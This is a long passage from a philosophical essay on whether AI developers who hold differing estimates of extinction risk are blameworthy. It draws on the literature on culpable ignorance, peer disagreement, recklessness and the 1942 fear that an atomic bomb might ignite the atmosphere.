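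FitzPatrick blames people for ignorance only when a vice, or a knowing wrong, lies behind it. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, thinks this excuses too many people. In an example he takes from Rosen, a surgeon forgets to double-check a patient's chart and orders type B blood for a type A patient. She need not be lazy or arrogant to make this mistake. Rudy holds her responsible because she should have known the patient's blood type and could have known it, meaning she had the necessary mental abilities and a fair opportunity to use them. He presumes that normal adults have both unless there is evidence against it, such as the surgeon's exhaustion during her third consecutive 12-hour shift. He considers her less to blame than someone who did the same thing knowingly.

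Rudy and FitzPatrick would disagree about B if B were humble, hard-working and curious about most things, but had been too busy to look into the risk. FitzPatrick would have trouble finding a vice that explains B's ignorance. Rudy could point out that B was able to look into the risk and had years to do it. Clifford wrote that a man who says he is too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe."

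The two accounts can also lead to different judgments of A. Suppose A was careful and open-minded but overlooked a serious flaw in an argument, one that A was quite capable of spotting. FitzPatrick would find little to blame A for, but Rudy might still call the ignorance culpable. If spotting the flaw had instead required a brilliant and original insight, Rudy would excuse A too.

Critics of capacity views say that nobody controls what occurs to them. In one of George Sher's examples, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there, and forgets the dog for hours. Levy argues that whether she remembers in time is partly a matter of chance, and that we cannot reasonably demand that chance go one way. This is a good objection for brief lapses like hers, but B did not need a thought to occur at the right moment. Reading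 about AI risk is a deliberate act, and B could have done it in any week of the job.

Harman, building on work by Nomy Arpaly, suggests instead that people are blameworthy when they act wrongly because they care too little about what matters morally. Most philosophers who hold such views still excuse factual mistakes, since a person who cares deeply about others can be wrong about what will hurt them. On such views, A has an excuse unless A accepted a low estimate of the risk out of indifference to the people it threatened.

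B's case depends on why B never looked. Angela Smith argues that failing to notice or remember something can reveal a lack of concern, as when someone forgets a friend's birthday. Loving parents usually check whether a swimming pool has a fence without being reminded. If B had heard the warnings and felt no curiosity about whether they were true, B seems not to have cared much about other people's lives. If B thought of the job as ordinary software work and had never heard a serious warning, B's failure to look reveals very little. Such ignorance would be hard to believe of anyone at a frontier developer in 2026, but it was easier to believe a decade ago.

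B may not have a false belief to offer as an excuse. If B would write 5% on a survey, like the typical researcher who had thought little about the subject, B may be closer to Alice than to Anne. Some philosophers think a belief can count toward blame even when the person is not thinking about it at the time. But that would not apply if B made up the number on the spot.

Finally, suppose B would have agreed with A after investigating. Then B's failure to investigate made no difference to what B did, and it is hard to say B should have known about a danger that B would not have found. But B still took a chance with other people's lives by not investigating. So a builder can be to blame for failing to investigate even when doing so would have changed nothing.

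### Not wanting to know

Some people stay ignorant on purpose. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance, and FitzPatrick quotes his description of someone who "wills not to know in order to have an excuse". An executive who asks the safety team not to write down its worst findings may be doing this. An engineer who avoids a talk on dangerous capabilities because it would make the job harder to enjoy may be doing it too. Even Rosen could accept that such people are to blame, since they usually know they are avoiding something they ought to face.

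Motivated reasoning is harder to judge. People who reason this way do look into the question, but they want a particular answer, and this affects which arguments they check for mistakes and when they stop looking. They may not realize this is happening. Builders have obvious reasons to want AI to be safe. They earn large salaries, many own shares in companies whose value depends on building more capable systems, and most of their friends at work build AI too.

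The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, who spends a lot of time with libertarians who tell her she has no obligation to pay taxes. She finds their arguments weak, but she wants to fit in, so she comes to judge that she need not pay, while part of her still believes she should. Ishtiyaque Haji, who has written about such cases, thinks the buried belief is enough to make her blameworthy. A researcher who had serious worries when joining a frontier AI developer, and whose worries faded without new evidence, might be in Susan's position.

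Loyalty can distort judgment, just as greed can. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who falsified data. Poehlman told a court that altering the data had come to seem right to him because the people in his lab depended on him for their salaries. For the same reason, a manager at an AI company could find it hard to conclude that the company should stop.

Whole groups can reason like this. Harman takes up the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's point that people who all benefit from a practice may fail to see that it is wrong because none of them wants to see it. If a builder's colleagues all think the work is safe, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless some of them were free to conclude otherwise.

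Clifford's shipowner was not aboard when his ship sank, and he collected the insurance. If AI kills everyone, its builders and their children will die too. This is good evidence that those who call the work safe mean it. It is much weaker evidence that they have been careful, because they are paid every month, while the danger is uncertain and may be years away. People often accept distant risks to their own lives for smaller immediate rewards, as smokers do.

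People on the other side have incentives too. A safety researcher's funding and reputation may depend on the danger being real, and C has a personal interest in believing that safety work at a frontier developer helps. It is also hard to tell how far money distorts builders' estimates, because people who already think AI is safe are more willing to take the jobs. Still, it is well known that financial interests can bias people, which is why many scientific journals ask authors to declare them. We can therefore expect builders to take precautions against this bias, and a builder who took none has a weaker excuse.

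### How much a builder must find out

People are not obliged to find out everything before they act. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a man who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He watched for signs but missed them through no fault of his own. He could have studied the property records first, but ordinary prudence does not require that of a walker, so he is not to blame. Rosen thinks we can demand far more of experts who make high-stakes decisions. They may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to find out.

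The stakes can give people good reason to look into a danger they consider unlikely, even if their own effect on the risk is tiny. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that comes to eight expected deaths. If a month of study has a one-in-ten chance of revealing this and persuading the engineer to do something harmless instead, it saves 0.8 lives on average, which most people would consider time well spent. These numbers are illustrative, and the engineer's real effect could be far smaller, especially if someone else would do the same work.

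Builders who feel certain that their work is safe still have a duty to have it examined. Clifford considered the objection that we should judge only what the shipowner does, and that he may believe what he likes if he has the ship examined. Clifford agreed that even a man who is sure of his ship must have it examined before he trusts other people's lives to it, but added that someone who holds a strong belief, or wants to, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. So confident builders should not rely only on their own investigation.

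An adequate inquiry would begin with the best arguments on both sides, in the words of the people who make them. A builder should then be able to say which step in the case for catastrophe they think fails, and how sure they are. They should discuss their view with a well-informed person who disagrees, and with someone whose income does not depend on the answer. They should also find out what their employer's own safety tests have shown, because employees can often see evidence that the public cannot. Writing down in advance which results would change their mind makes it harder to explain those results away later.

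The inquiry also has to continue. Clifford denied that anyone could look into a question once and treat it as settled for good. If A studied the risk in 2022 and has not returned to it since, A is relying on an old assessment of systems that were very different from today's.

How much of this a builder must do depends on the job. Executives who decide whether to train or release a system should do all of it, and they have staff to help them. A junior engineer can reasonably leave many technical questions to specialists. But deferring to the company's specialists would not easily reassure an engineer at Anthropic, since Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment work, shares the fear of extinction.

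Builders can do all this and still get the answer wrong. Rosen imagines that President Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima, but that he gave the order after reviewing the moral arguments as thoroughly as such a grave decision required. Rosen concludes that Truman would not be to blame, even if the wrong was "monumental". A might have the same defence, but only if A's review matched the gravity of the decision. A few evenings of reading would hardly be enough for someone with real influence over what a frontier developer builds.

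### Mistaken values

A's mistake, if it is one, is about the facts. Another builder may have the facts right but be wrong about what matters, for example by giving no weight to people who have not been born yet. If superintelligence would end all deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be justified for people alive today. If the delay would lower it by only half a point, this builder will press ahead, while someone who also counts future generations will probably want to wait. If the delay would lower it by two points, the interests of people alive today are enough to justify waiting, so the builder cannot use this view of future people as an excuse.

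Suppose it is a moral mistake to give future people no weight. Rosen thinks moral mistakes excuse people on the same terms as factual ones. He describes a lord in ancient Sumer who keeps slaves at a time when nobody has ever objected to slavery. It would have taken a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong, so Rosen condemns what the lord does but does not blame him for it. He says the same of an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not for his daughters', because everyone he respects takes this for granted.

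Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017), in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, defend the opposite view, the asymmetry thesis, which holds that blameless ignorance of facts excuses people in a way that ignorance of morality does not. In their example, an employer named Ayn knows exactly how much her demands harm her workers but does not see that exploiting them is wrong. Her conduct is wrong because of this harm, which she knows about but is unmoved by. Alvarez and Littlejohn think it would be strange to blame a man for extorting money from vulnerable people only if he regarded extortion as immoral.

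Brian Weatherson argues that a mistaken moral belief generally does not excuse wrongdoing. One objection is that we should treat uncertainty about moral principles the same way we treat uncertainty about facts. A review of his book *Normative Externalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he accepts that his view treats them differently and denies that this is a problem.

The two sides may partly have different kinds of blame in mind. Rosen asks whether it is fair to hold something against a person who could not reasonably have known better. Defenders of the asymmetry care more about what an act reveals about how a person regards others. The Sumerian lord could deserve the second kind of blame even if he does not deserve the first.

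On the asymmetry thesis, a builder who ignores future people has no excuse, because they know that extinction would prevent countless people from ever living and do not care. On Rosen's view, whether they have an excuse depends on how they reached their position. A builder who has studied the arguments and concluded that never coming into existence wrongs nobody could have the same defence as Truman. A builder who has never considered the question has a weaker excuse than the Sumerian lord, because the case for future generations is easy to find.

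But this builder is also less clearly mistaken than the lord or Ayn. The lord and Ayn harm real people whose suffering they can see, whereas careful philosophers still disagree about what we owe to people who might never exist. The builder's view also need not come from contempt for anyone, since the builder may be in a hurry because living people are ill and dying. Harman would say that careful thought does not excuse the view if it is wrong. Even so, anyone who blames the builder on that ground has to be confident of the answer to one of the hardest questions in ethics.

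## Whether both sides can be reasonable, and whether they may blame each other

Calling A's view of AI risk legitimate could mean that A's estimate is rational given the evidence, that A is blameless for holding it, or that A may act on it. A view can be legitimate in one of these senses but not the others. People often say that reasonable people disagree about AI risk, and some conclude that nobody should hold A's work against A because A's view is as legitimate as C's. That conclusion may not follow if A's view is legitimate in only some of these senses.

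Someone can hold an irrational belief without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) discusses Alvin Plantinga's suggestion that people who go on believing what seems true to them are doing the best they can. His opponents answer that doing one's best may excuse a belief without justifying it. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. People who have measured both lines still see one as longer, but they no longer have good reason to believe that it is. Conversely, a builder who reads only the reassuring half of the literature may draw a rational conclusion from it and still be to blame for not reading the rest.

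A person whose belief is rational and blameless may still not be permitted to act on it. Suppose two competent engineers carefully inspect an old bridge. One puts the chance that it will collapse under a loaded school bus at 0.1%, and the other puts it at 15%. Even if both estimates are reasonable, the first engineer may not wave the bus across on the basis of that estimate alone. Whether the engineer may do so also depends on how many children are on board, whether there is another route and whose decision it is, and none of these facts concern how well the engineers reasoned.

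Actions also differ from beliefs because people cannot avoid choosing how to act. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a doctor and her colleagues agree that the choice between surgery and medication is too close to call. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but her patient goes without surgery while she does. Likewise, an AI company is not training a dangerous system while it decides whether to do so. People who want to build quickly would add that waiting has drawbacks too.

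### Can the same evidence support both estimates?

A and C may have read the same papers. According to the uniqueness thesis, exactly one level of confidence in a claim is rational given a body of evidence. If so, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. Kelly notes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that Richard Feldman accepts uniqueness and that Roger White argued for it at length without endorsing it.

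White's best-known argument against permissivism is that it makes belief arbitrary. Suppose a juror thinks the evidence makes it equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. The juror could then save time by taking a pill that produces one of these beliefs at random, since either would be rational. This is clearly a bad way to reach a verdict, so White doubts that the same evidence can ever make both beliefs rational.

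Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield, who think people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence, reply that people have their own standards for weighing evidence. Those standards give them a reason to think the matter through instead of taking a pill that would give them a belief at random. This fits the AI dispute quite well. The sceptics and the worried specialists in the 2023 adversarial collaboration differed over how much evidence it takes to believe that something will happen when it never has before, and both standards may be defensible.

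Kelly finds uniqueness especially implausible when applied to degrees of confidence. If one person is 70% sure of something and another is very slightly less sure on the same evidence, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is less than fully rational. It also implies that only one set of probabilities is rational to start from before any evidence. Kelly points out that even philosophers who want strict limits on starting probabilities usually reject that idea.

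But accepting small differences does not commit anyone to accepting a 150-fold difference. In the five-step argument for catastrophe, A and C would reach their estimates if one gave each step a probability of 25% and the other gave each step 68%. If the evidence permits any probability in that range at each step, A and C can both be reasonable. If it permits only 40% to 50%, reasonable estimates of catastrophe run from about 1% to about 3%, which excludes both A's and C's. So permissivists still have to argue about the evidence for each step.

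Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that permissivism is attractive partly because it seems to let us regard everyone in a dispute as rational, but that it often fails to do so. It fails in the debate about AI because critics who call the case for doom unfalsifiable think its supporters have made a mistake, not that they are applying different but equally good standards.

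People can also reason well from a belief they should never have had. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Jack hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder, though he has five pets and an old house that makes odd noises. He finds nobody upstairs and infers that the intruder must be downstairs. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous could conclude after each harmless model that the next one must be dangerous. Someone convinced that AI is safe could likewise explain away each model that misbehaves.

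### Should they move toward each other?

Suppose that A's estimate was rational when A formed it, and that A then learns of C's. David Christensen compares such cases to splitting a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely, which is known as the equal weight view. This does not require either friend to believe that the share is $44.

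The equal weight view includes a principle of independence, under which the first friend may discount the second's answer if the second has had more wine or did not double-check, but not merely because her answer was $45.

Adam Elga supports the equal weight view with an argument about horse races. Suppose two spectators consider each other equally good judges and disagree about the winners of many close races. If one of them could be 70% sure of being right in each disagreement, that spectator could eventually conclude, without checking any results, that the other was a much worse judge, which Elga considers absurd.

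Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis 20%, another gives it 80%, and the evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They learn each other's estimates and both move to 80%, which is reasonable on the equal weight view even though neither had good grounds for it. Colleagues at an AI company could reassure each other in this way, and members of a campaign against AI could frighten each other.

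Kelly's own view, the total evidence view, is that the other person's opinion is evidence but the original evidence still counts. The person who read the original evidence correctly can therefore hold their view more firmly than the person who misread it. This seems right, but A and C both think they read the evidence correctly, and neither can check that just by thinking it over again.

The equal weight view also has trouble with disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. Someone who always moves toward their peers' views will sometimes meet a peer who rejects that policy, and will then have to move toward rejecting it too. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concedes that conciliatory views can therefore lead to incoherent advice. He recommends moving toward peers' views on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception does not cover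 A's disagreement with C, which is about AI.

### Who is a peer about something that has never happened?

All of this assumes that we can tell who is a peer, which is easiest when people have a track record. The encyclopedia's example is two students, Janice and Danny, who answer maths problems. They know that when their answers differ, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong 20% of the time, but nobody has a record like this for predicting human extinction.

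Waiting would not do much to settle whose estimate of the risk is right. Suppose A puts the chance of a catastrophe over some period at 0.1%, C puts it at 15%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the period passes safely, the observer should raise the chance that A was right only from 50% to 54%. A catastrophe would favour C by 150 to 1, but if it killed everyone, nobody could use the evidence.

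Without a track record, people have to compare qualifications. A machine-learning engineer knows how current systems behave, a superforecaster knows how often confident predictions fail, and a specialist in AI risk may have spent ten years on the arguments. Nobody knows which kind of knowledge matters most here. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that novices can also judge experts by their arguments, their credentials, their agreement with other experts and their possible biases. But the experts on AI are divided, and both sides have interests that could bias them.

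Elga thinks that people with very different outlooks often do not regard each other as peers. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and the equal weight view does not require her to move her opinion towards Beth's. If Ann set all these questions aside, she would have no clear basis for judging Beth. A and C probably also disagree about several related questions, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could correct it.

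This reply makes it easy to dismiss opponents. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged people to say openly what they believe about the danger. In the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, Soares doubted that many people who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was small. Another commenter pointed to Quintin Pope, a critic who had written about Yudkowsky's arguments and who, as the commenter recalled, put the risk at around 1%. Anyone who counts only worried people as well informed will find that well-informed people are worried. People who treat fear of extinction as a sign that someone does not understand AI can just as easily make the same mistake.

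Often we do not know who is better placed to judge. The encyclopedia suggests that we should then respond much as we would to a peer. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if nobody can tell who is heavier, we make decisions that depend on their weight as if they weighed the same. If this is right, A cannot keep the 0.1% estimate merely because nobody has shown that C is A's equal.

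### What happens if A and C split the difference

The ordinary average of 0.1% and 15% is about 7.6%. Another natural way to combine them is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. A's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 999 and C's are 15 to 85, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 75, or a probability of about 1.3%.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if A thinks that either A or C has the right figure, with equal probability. The geometric mean is appealing when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. However, one very worried person can dominate an ordinary average, and one very confident sceptic can dominate a geometric mean. If A had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the ordinary average would have stayed at about 7.5%, while the geometric mean would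 have fallen to 0.04%. Kelly's illustrations of the equal weight view use ordinary averages, but Elga does not think that giving someone's opinion its proper weight always means averaging.

Both methods raise A's estimate at least thirteenfold. The expected number of deaths among eight billion people rises from 8 million to about 100 million on the geometric method and 600 million on the ordinary one. On either method, A would then need to justify the work, just as C does. C's estimate would fall, but not enough to remove that need.

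A could reply that 0.1% already takes people like C into account. On ordinary averaging, A must then think C is almost certainly wrong. Even if A otherwise considered the risk to be zero, a 1-in-150 chance that C's figure was correct would alone bring A's estimate to 0.1%. A would need very good reasons to be that sure C is wrong.

A steadfast thinker would say that A may have such reasons. Peter van Inwagen, for example, has argued that people can have insights they cannot fully communicate. After years of training AI systems, A might know things that no paper conveys. Feldman answers that the other person may have private evidence too. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking at a university quad, where one sees the dean and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, but both should become much less confident.

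Suppose A is quite steadfast and gives C's opinion only a tenth of the total weight. The ordinary average is still about 1.6%, but the geometric method gives only about 0.17%. So a steadfast builder can stay close to the original estimate with the geometric method but not with the ordinary average. Given how much is at stake, A should not rely on the more convenient method without a good reason to prefer it.

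### Blaming people who expect no harm

In the discussion of Soares's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who fear AI should "morally stigmatize" those who lead, staff, fund and defend the industry, and should call them evil. He wrote that people naturally condemn anyone who threatens their children, so the public will not take a warning seriously if those who give it refuse to condemn anyone. He wanted to offer redemption to employees who later blew the whistle.

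A researcher who works on making AI more powerful at Anthropic disagreed. The researcher thought that most employees of AI companies are somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and principled people trying hard to improve the world. In the researcher's view, they usually break no moral rule by taking the job, because they do not expect the harm that their critics expect, and it is fairer to condemn specific acts, such as breaking commitments or hiding one's beliefs to win favour. The researcher thought that their own work reduced existential risk on balance, but gave a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful.

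That 25% is the chance that the researcher's own choice was badly wrong, not an estimate of the risk of extinction. So the researcher's defence of other employees does not apply to the researcher. A can say that the harm was unexpected, but someone who saw a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm needs the kind of justification that C needs.

One critic replied that ignorance does not absolve people of responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam should help the customers who lost money. This is persuasive, but it supports a duty to repair harm, which a person can have without deserving blame. The researcher agreed that it was reasonable to accuse people at major AI companies of something like negligence or willful ignorance, and thought this might be the main moral failing of many of them. That accusation fits B much better than A.

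The researcher also thought that working for an AI company required less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if the effects could be much worse. Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI employees felt morally superior mainly because society had not yet stigmatized their industry. Miller's comparison leaves out that tobacco is certain to kill people, whereas the danger from AI is disputed. Yet even on A's estimate of the risk, the expected number of deaths from AI equals the number tobacco causes in a year.

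A closer comparison is with cigarette companies in the early 1950s, when major studies were beginning to link smoking to lung cancer. To judge an executive of that time, we would want to know what he had read, what he privately believed and whether he wanted to find out the truth, and these are the right questions to ask about AI builders too.

The researcher did think that failing to engage seriously with the warnings reflected badly on a person's character, but that most people in the same position would have the same failing. Another commenter objected that most people never seek so much influence over others, and that those who do must make sure they use it well. The commenter's argument is better, because a failing that does little harm in most jobs can be very serious in someone who helps build a technology that could kill everyone.

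Stigma may still be the wrong response. One commenter suggested telling people that their work is evil without calling them evil, because calling them evil closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change. Miller replied that a decade of respectful conversation had failed, while AI companies paid people enough to ignore their qualms. An alignment researcher at OpenAI doubted that stigma would be effective, found the Nazi comparisons in the discussion abhorrent, and did not want to talk to people who made them.

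Nobody in the discussion had good evidence about whether stigma would slow AI development. Even if it did, the stigma would fall on all four builders alike, though they differ greatly in what they believe and why they do the work. It might also drive out the most conscientious employees first, since they care most about moral criticism. People who think the work is intolerably dangerous can try to have it banned without treating everyone who does it as wicked.

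### The opposite accusation

Some people who want AI to advance quickly accuse those who would slow it of causing deaths. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". His examples of deaths that AI could prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also calls the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, "deeply immoral".

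Andreessen has a serious point. If advanced AI would prevent even 1% of the world's deaths, a year's delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Anyone who causes such a delay has to take those deaths into account. Most of us accept this about medicine, where a regulator who holds up an effective drug without good reason is partly responsible for the patients who die waiting. His example of nuclear power is also fair, since many countries that could have built more of it burned coal instead, and air pollution from coal has killed a great many people.

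But "murder" is the wrong word, because murderers normally intend to kill or seriously injure someone, and people who want to slow AI are trying to save lives. Builders don't intend anyone's death either, so their critics should not call them murderers. Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", which is hard to reconcile with accusing people of murder.

In a critical commentary, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down. It is easier to answer yes now, because the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would hold back general-purpose systems that scientists and doctors could use. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen's accusation is weakest here, because he counts the deaths that delay could cause but gives no estimate of those that speed could cause.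 His expected benefits are also predictions about technology that does not exist yet, so they call for as much caution as predictions of catastrophe.

### Judging both sides by the same standard

People on either side who blame the other should be able to identify a fault besides the opinion they reject. It is circular to conclude that A is willfully blind because A puts the risk at 0.1%, or that people are hysterical because they want a pause. This requirement applies the principle of independence from the restaurant example to blame. Someone who refuses to read the other side's arguments, or whose public statements contradict their private estimates, has a fault that even people who share their view can recognize.

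Accusers also have to judge unexpected harm by the same rule on both sides. If builders are to blame only for harm they expected or should have foreseen, the same goes for campaigners who sincerely believe a pause would lead to few deaths. If ignorance is no excuse for builders, it would also be no excuse for campaigners if a pause went badly. One LessWrong commenter, who seemed to put the risk at about 25%, was unwilling to say simply that AI development should stop, because a movement to stop it might make things much worse. The commenter compared saying so to the way leftists in Iran confidently said the Shah's regime should end, when so much depended on how it ended.

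People who think their opponents could be right about the risk should be less sure that those opponents are doing wrong, but can still oppose them. Someone who shares C's estimate of a 15% chance of disaster can campaign for a law against A's work while thinking that A is careful and has probably made an honest mistake.

D cannot use A's excuse, because D agrees with the critics that the risk is 15%. The existence of reasonable sceptics does not show that D expected no harm. Even if D gave A's opinion equal weight, D's estimate would still be between 1.3% and 7.6%, and D's only reason for taking the risk would still be the pay.

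## Taking a risk one knows about: recklessness and what could justify it

D expects a 15% chance of catastrophe and goes to work anyway. Lawyers call this kind of fault recklessness. Its most influential definition in the United States comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws. Under the code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their conduct will cause harm. Given the purpose of their conduct and what they know, disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would do in their situation.

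Although prosecutors are unlikely to charge anyone under this definition for training an AI model, it is a useful moral test because it separates four points a builder might dispute: whether they were aware of the risk, whether it was substantial, whether anything justified it, and how far they fell short of decent behaviour.

A person consciously disregards a risk if they know about it and go ahead anyway, even if it worries them. D does this, and so does A, because a 0.1% risk is small but not zero. B never thought about the danger, so B may be negligent but not reckless.

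C is in a different position, because the code concerns risks that people create by their own conduct, and C believes that C's work makes catastrophe less likely. Similarly, firefighters know that people may die in a fire, but they don't create that danger. If C were certain that the work reduced the risk, C would not be reckless, however high C thought the total risk was.

Few people in C's job can be that certain. The Anthropic researcher who saw a 25% chance that their work was "a horrible mistake" was knowingly taking that risk. Suppose C thinks the work is 75% likely to lower the probability of extinction and 25% likely to raise it. The work then lowers the probability on average only if the possible increase is less than three times the possible decrease. So C needs to estimate how much the work could raise the probability, as well as how likely it is to do so.

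The code's standard is what a law-abiding person would do, and a whole industry can fall short of it, so D can't meet it merely by pointing out that thousands of colleagues do the same job for the same reason. Earning a living is a good purpose, and it justifies many small risks to others, such as those a delivery driver creates. But it is a poor reason to help endanger everyone alive, especially for someone who could earn a good salary elsewhere.

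### How a small probability can be a substantial risk

The code gives no number for "substantial". A one-in-a-thousand chance of denting a parked car hardly matters, but the same chance of killing a pedestrian does. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

With about 8.2 billion people alive, A's 0.1% means 8.2 million expected deaths, and C's and D's 15% means about 1.2 billion. Around 170,000 people die every day from all causes, so the first figure equals about seven weeks of deaths worldwide and the second about twenty years.

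These totals cover all AI development, but even one engineer's tiny share can be serious. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger causes one-sixth of an expected death. An engineer whose work raises the chance of extinction by one in fifty billion causes about as many expected deaths.

This reasoning can be abused. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens an astronomically large harm if refused. If any threat counts as long as the harm is big enough, it seems we should pay. Price answers that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are very far from tiny. That is true of the total risk, though not of one engineer's share. Still, that share is a small part of a danger many experts take seriously, whereas we have no reason to believe the mugger.

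Regulators of other dangerous technologies aim for much lower risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is at most one accident that damages a reactor's core in every 10,000 years of operation, and such an accident might kill nobody. US aviation regulators ask airliner manufacturers to show that a failure that would cause a crash is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Price estimates that roughly one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could destroy the species. A's estimate is 10,000 times higher than this limit, and C's and D's are 1.5 million times higher.

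These comparisons are harsh on A, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and people might create superintelligence only once. It is fairer to consider the risk to each person. A 0.1% chance of death is a little more than a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces in a year. Many people would accept that risk for a large enough benefit.

Limits like these also help only if people agree on how large the risk is. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put it at about 1 in 100 per launch. That gap is even wider than the one between A and C. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

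Price recounts that Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. A has studied the risk far more carefully than those managers did. But if A works to a tight release schedule, A should be suspicious of any low estimate of the risk that allows the release to go ahead on time.

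Price also argues that the two sides have unequal burdens of proof, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* described warnings about extinction from AI as fearmongering. Price called this description "little short of reckless" for people who lacked the expertise to rule the danger out. Price's argument is a good reason to investigate the risk and prepare for it, but it does not settle whether to build, because people may also die if the AI is not built.

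### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists faced a question like this in 1942, when a group planning the first atomic bomb met at Berkeley. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released could make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not rule it out. Robert Oppenheimer took the train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

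They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they pressed ahead while trying to work out the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945.

A year later, Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a secret report. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays, and found that the losses were always greater. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion reactions and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse even less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

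Bethe (1946) was already confident that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". The air around a bomb reaches about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there the main fusion reactions take millions of years. Stars stay hot because their radiation escapes very slowly, but a small pocket of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When a professor repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition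 was "simply impossible".

Others have since changed the number. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the original. Jason Matheny gave a much more alarming account when he directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published it. He said that Enrico Fermi may have put the chance as high as 10%, and that the calculations showing ignition was impossible came only after the test. Bethe's early estimates are hard to reconcile with that timing, though the full report did come after the test.

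Bethe was right that the laws of physics, not chance, determine whether air can burn. But before the test, the physicists still had to ask how likely they were to have made a mistake. Experts in their field did make serious ones. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

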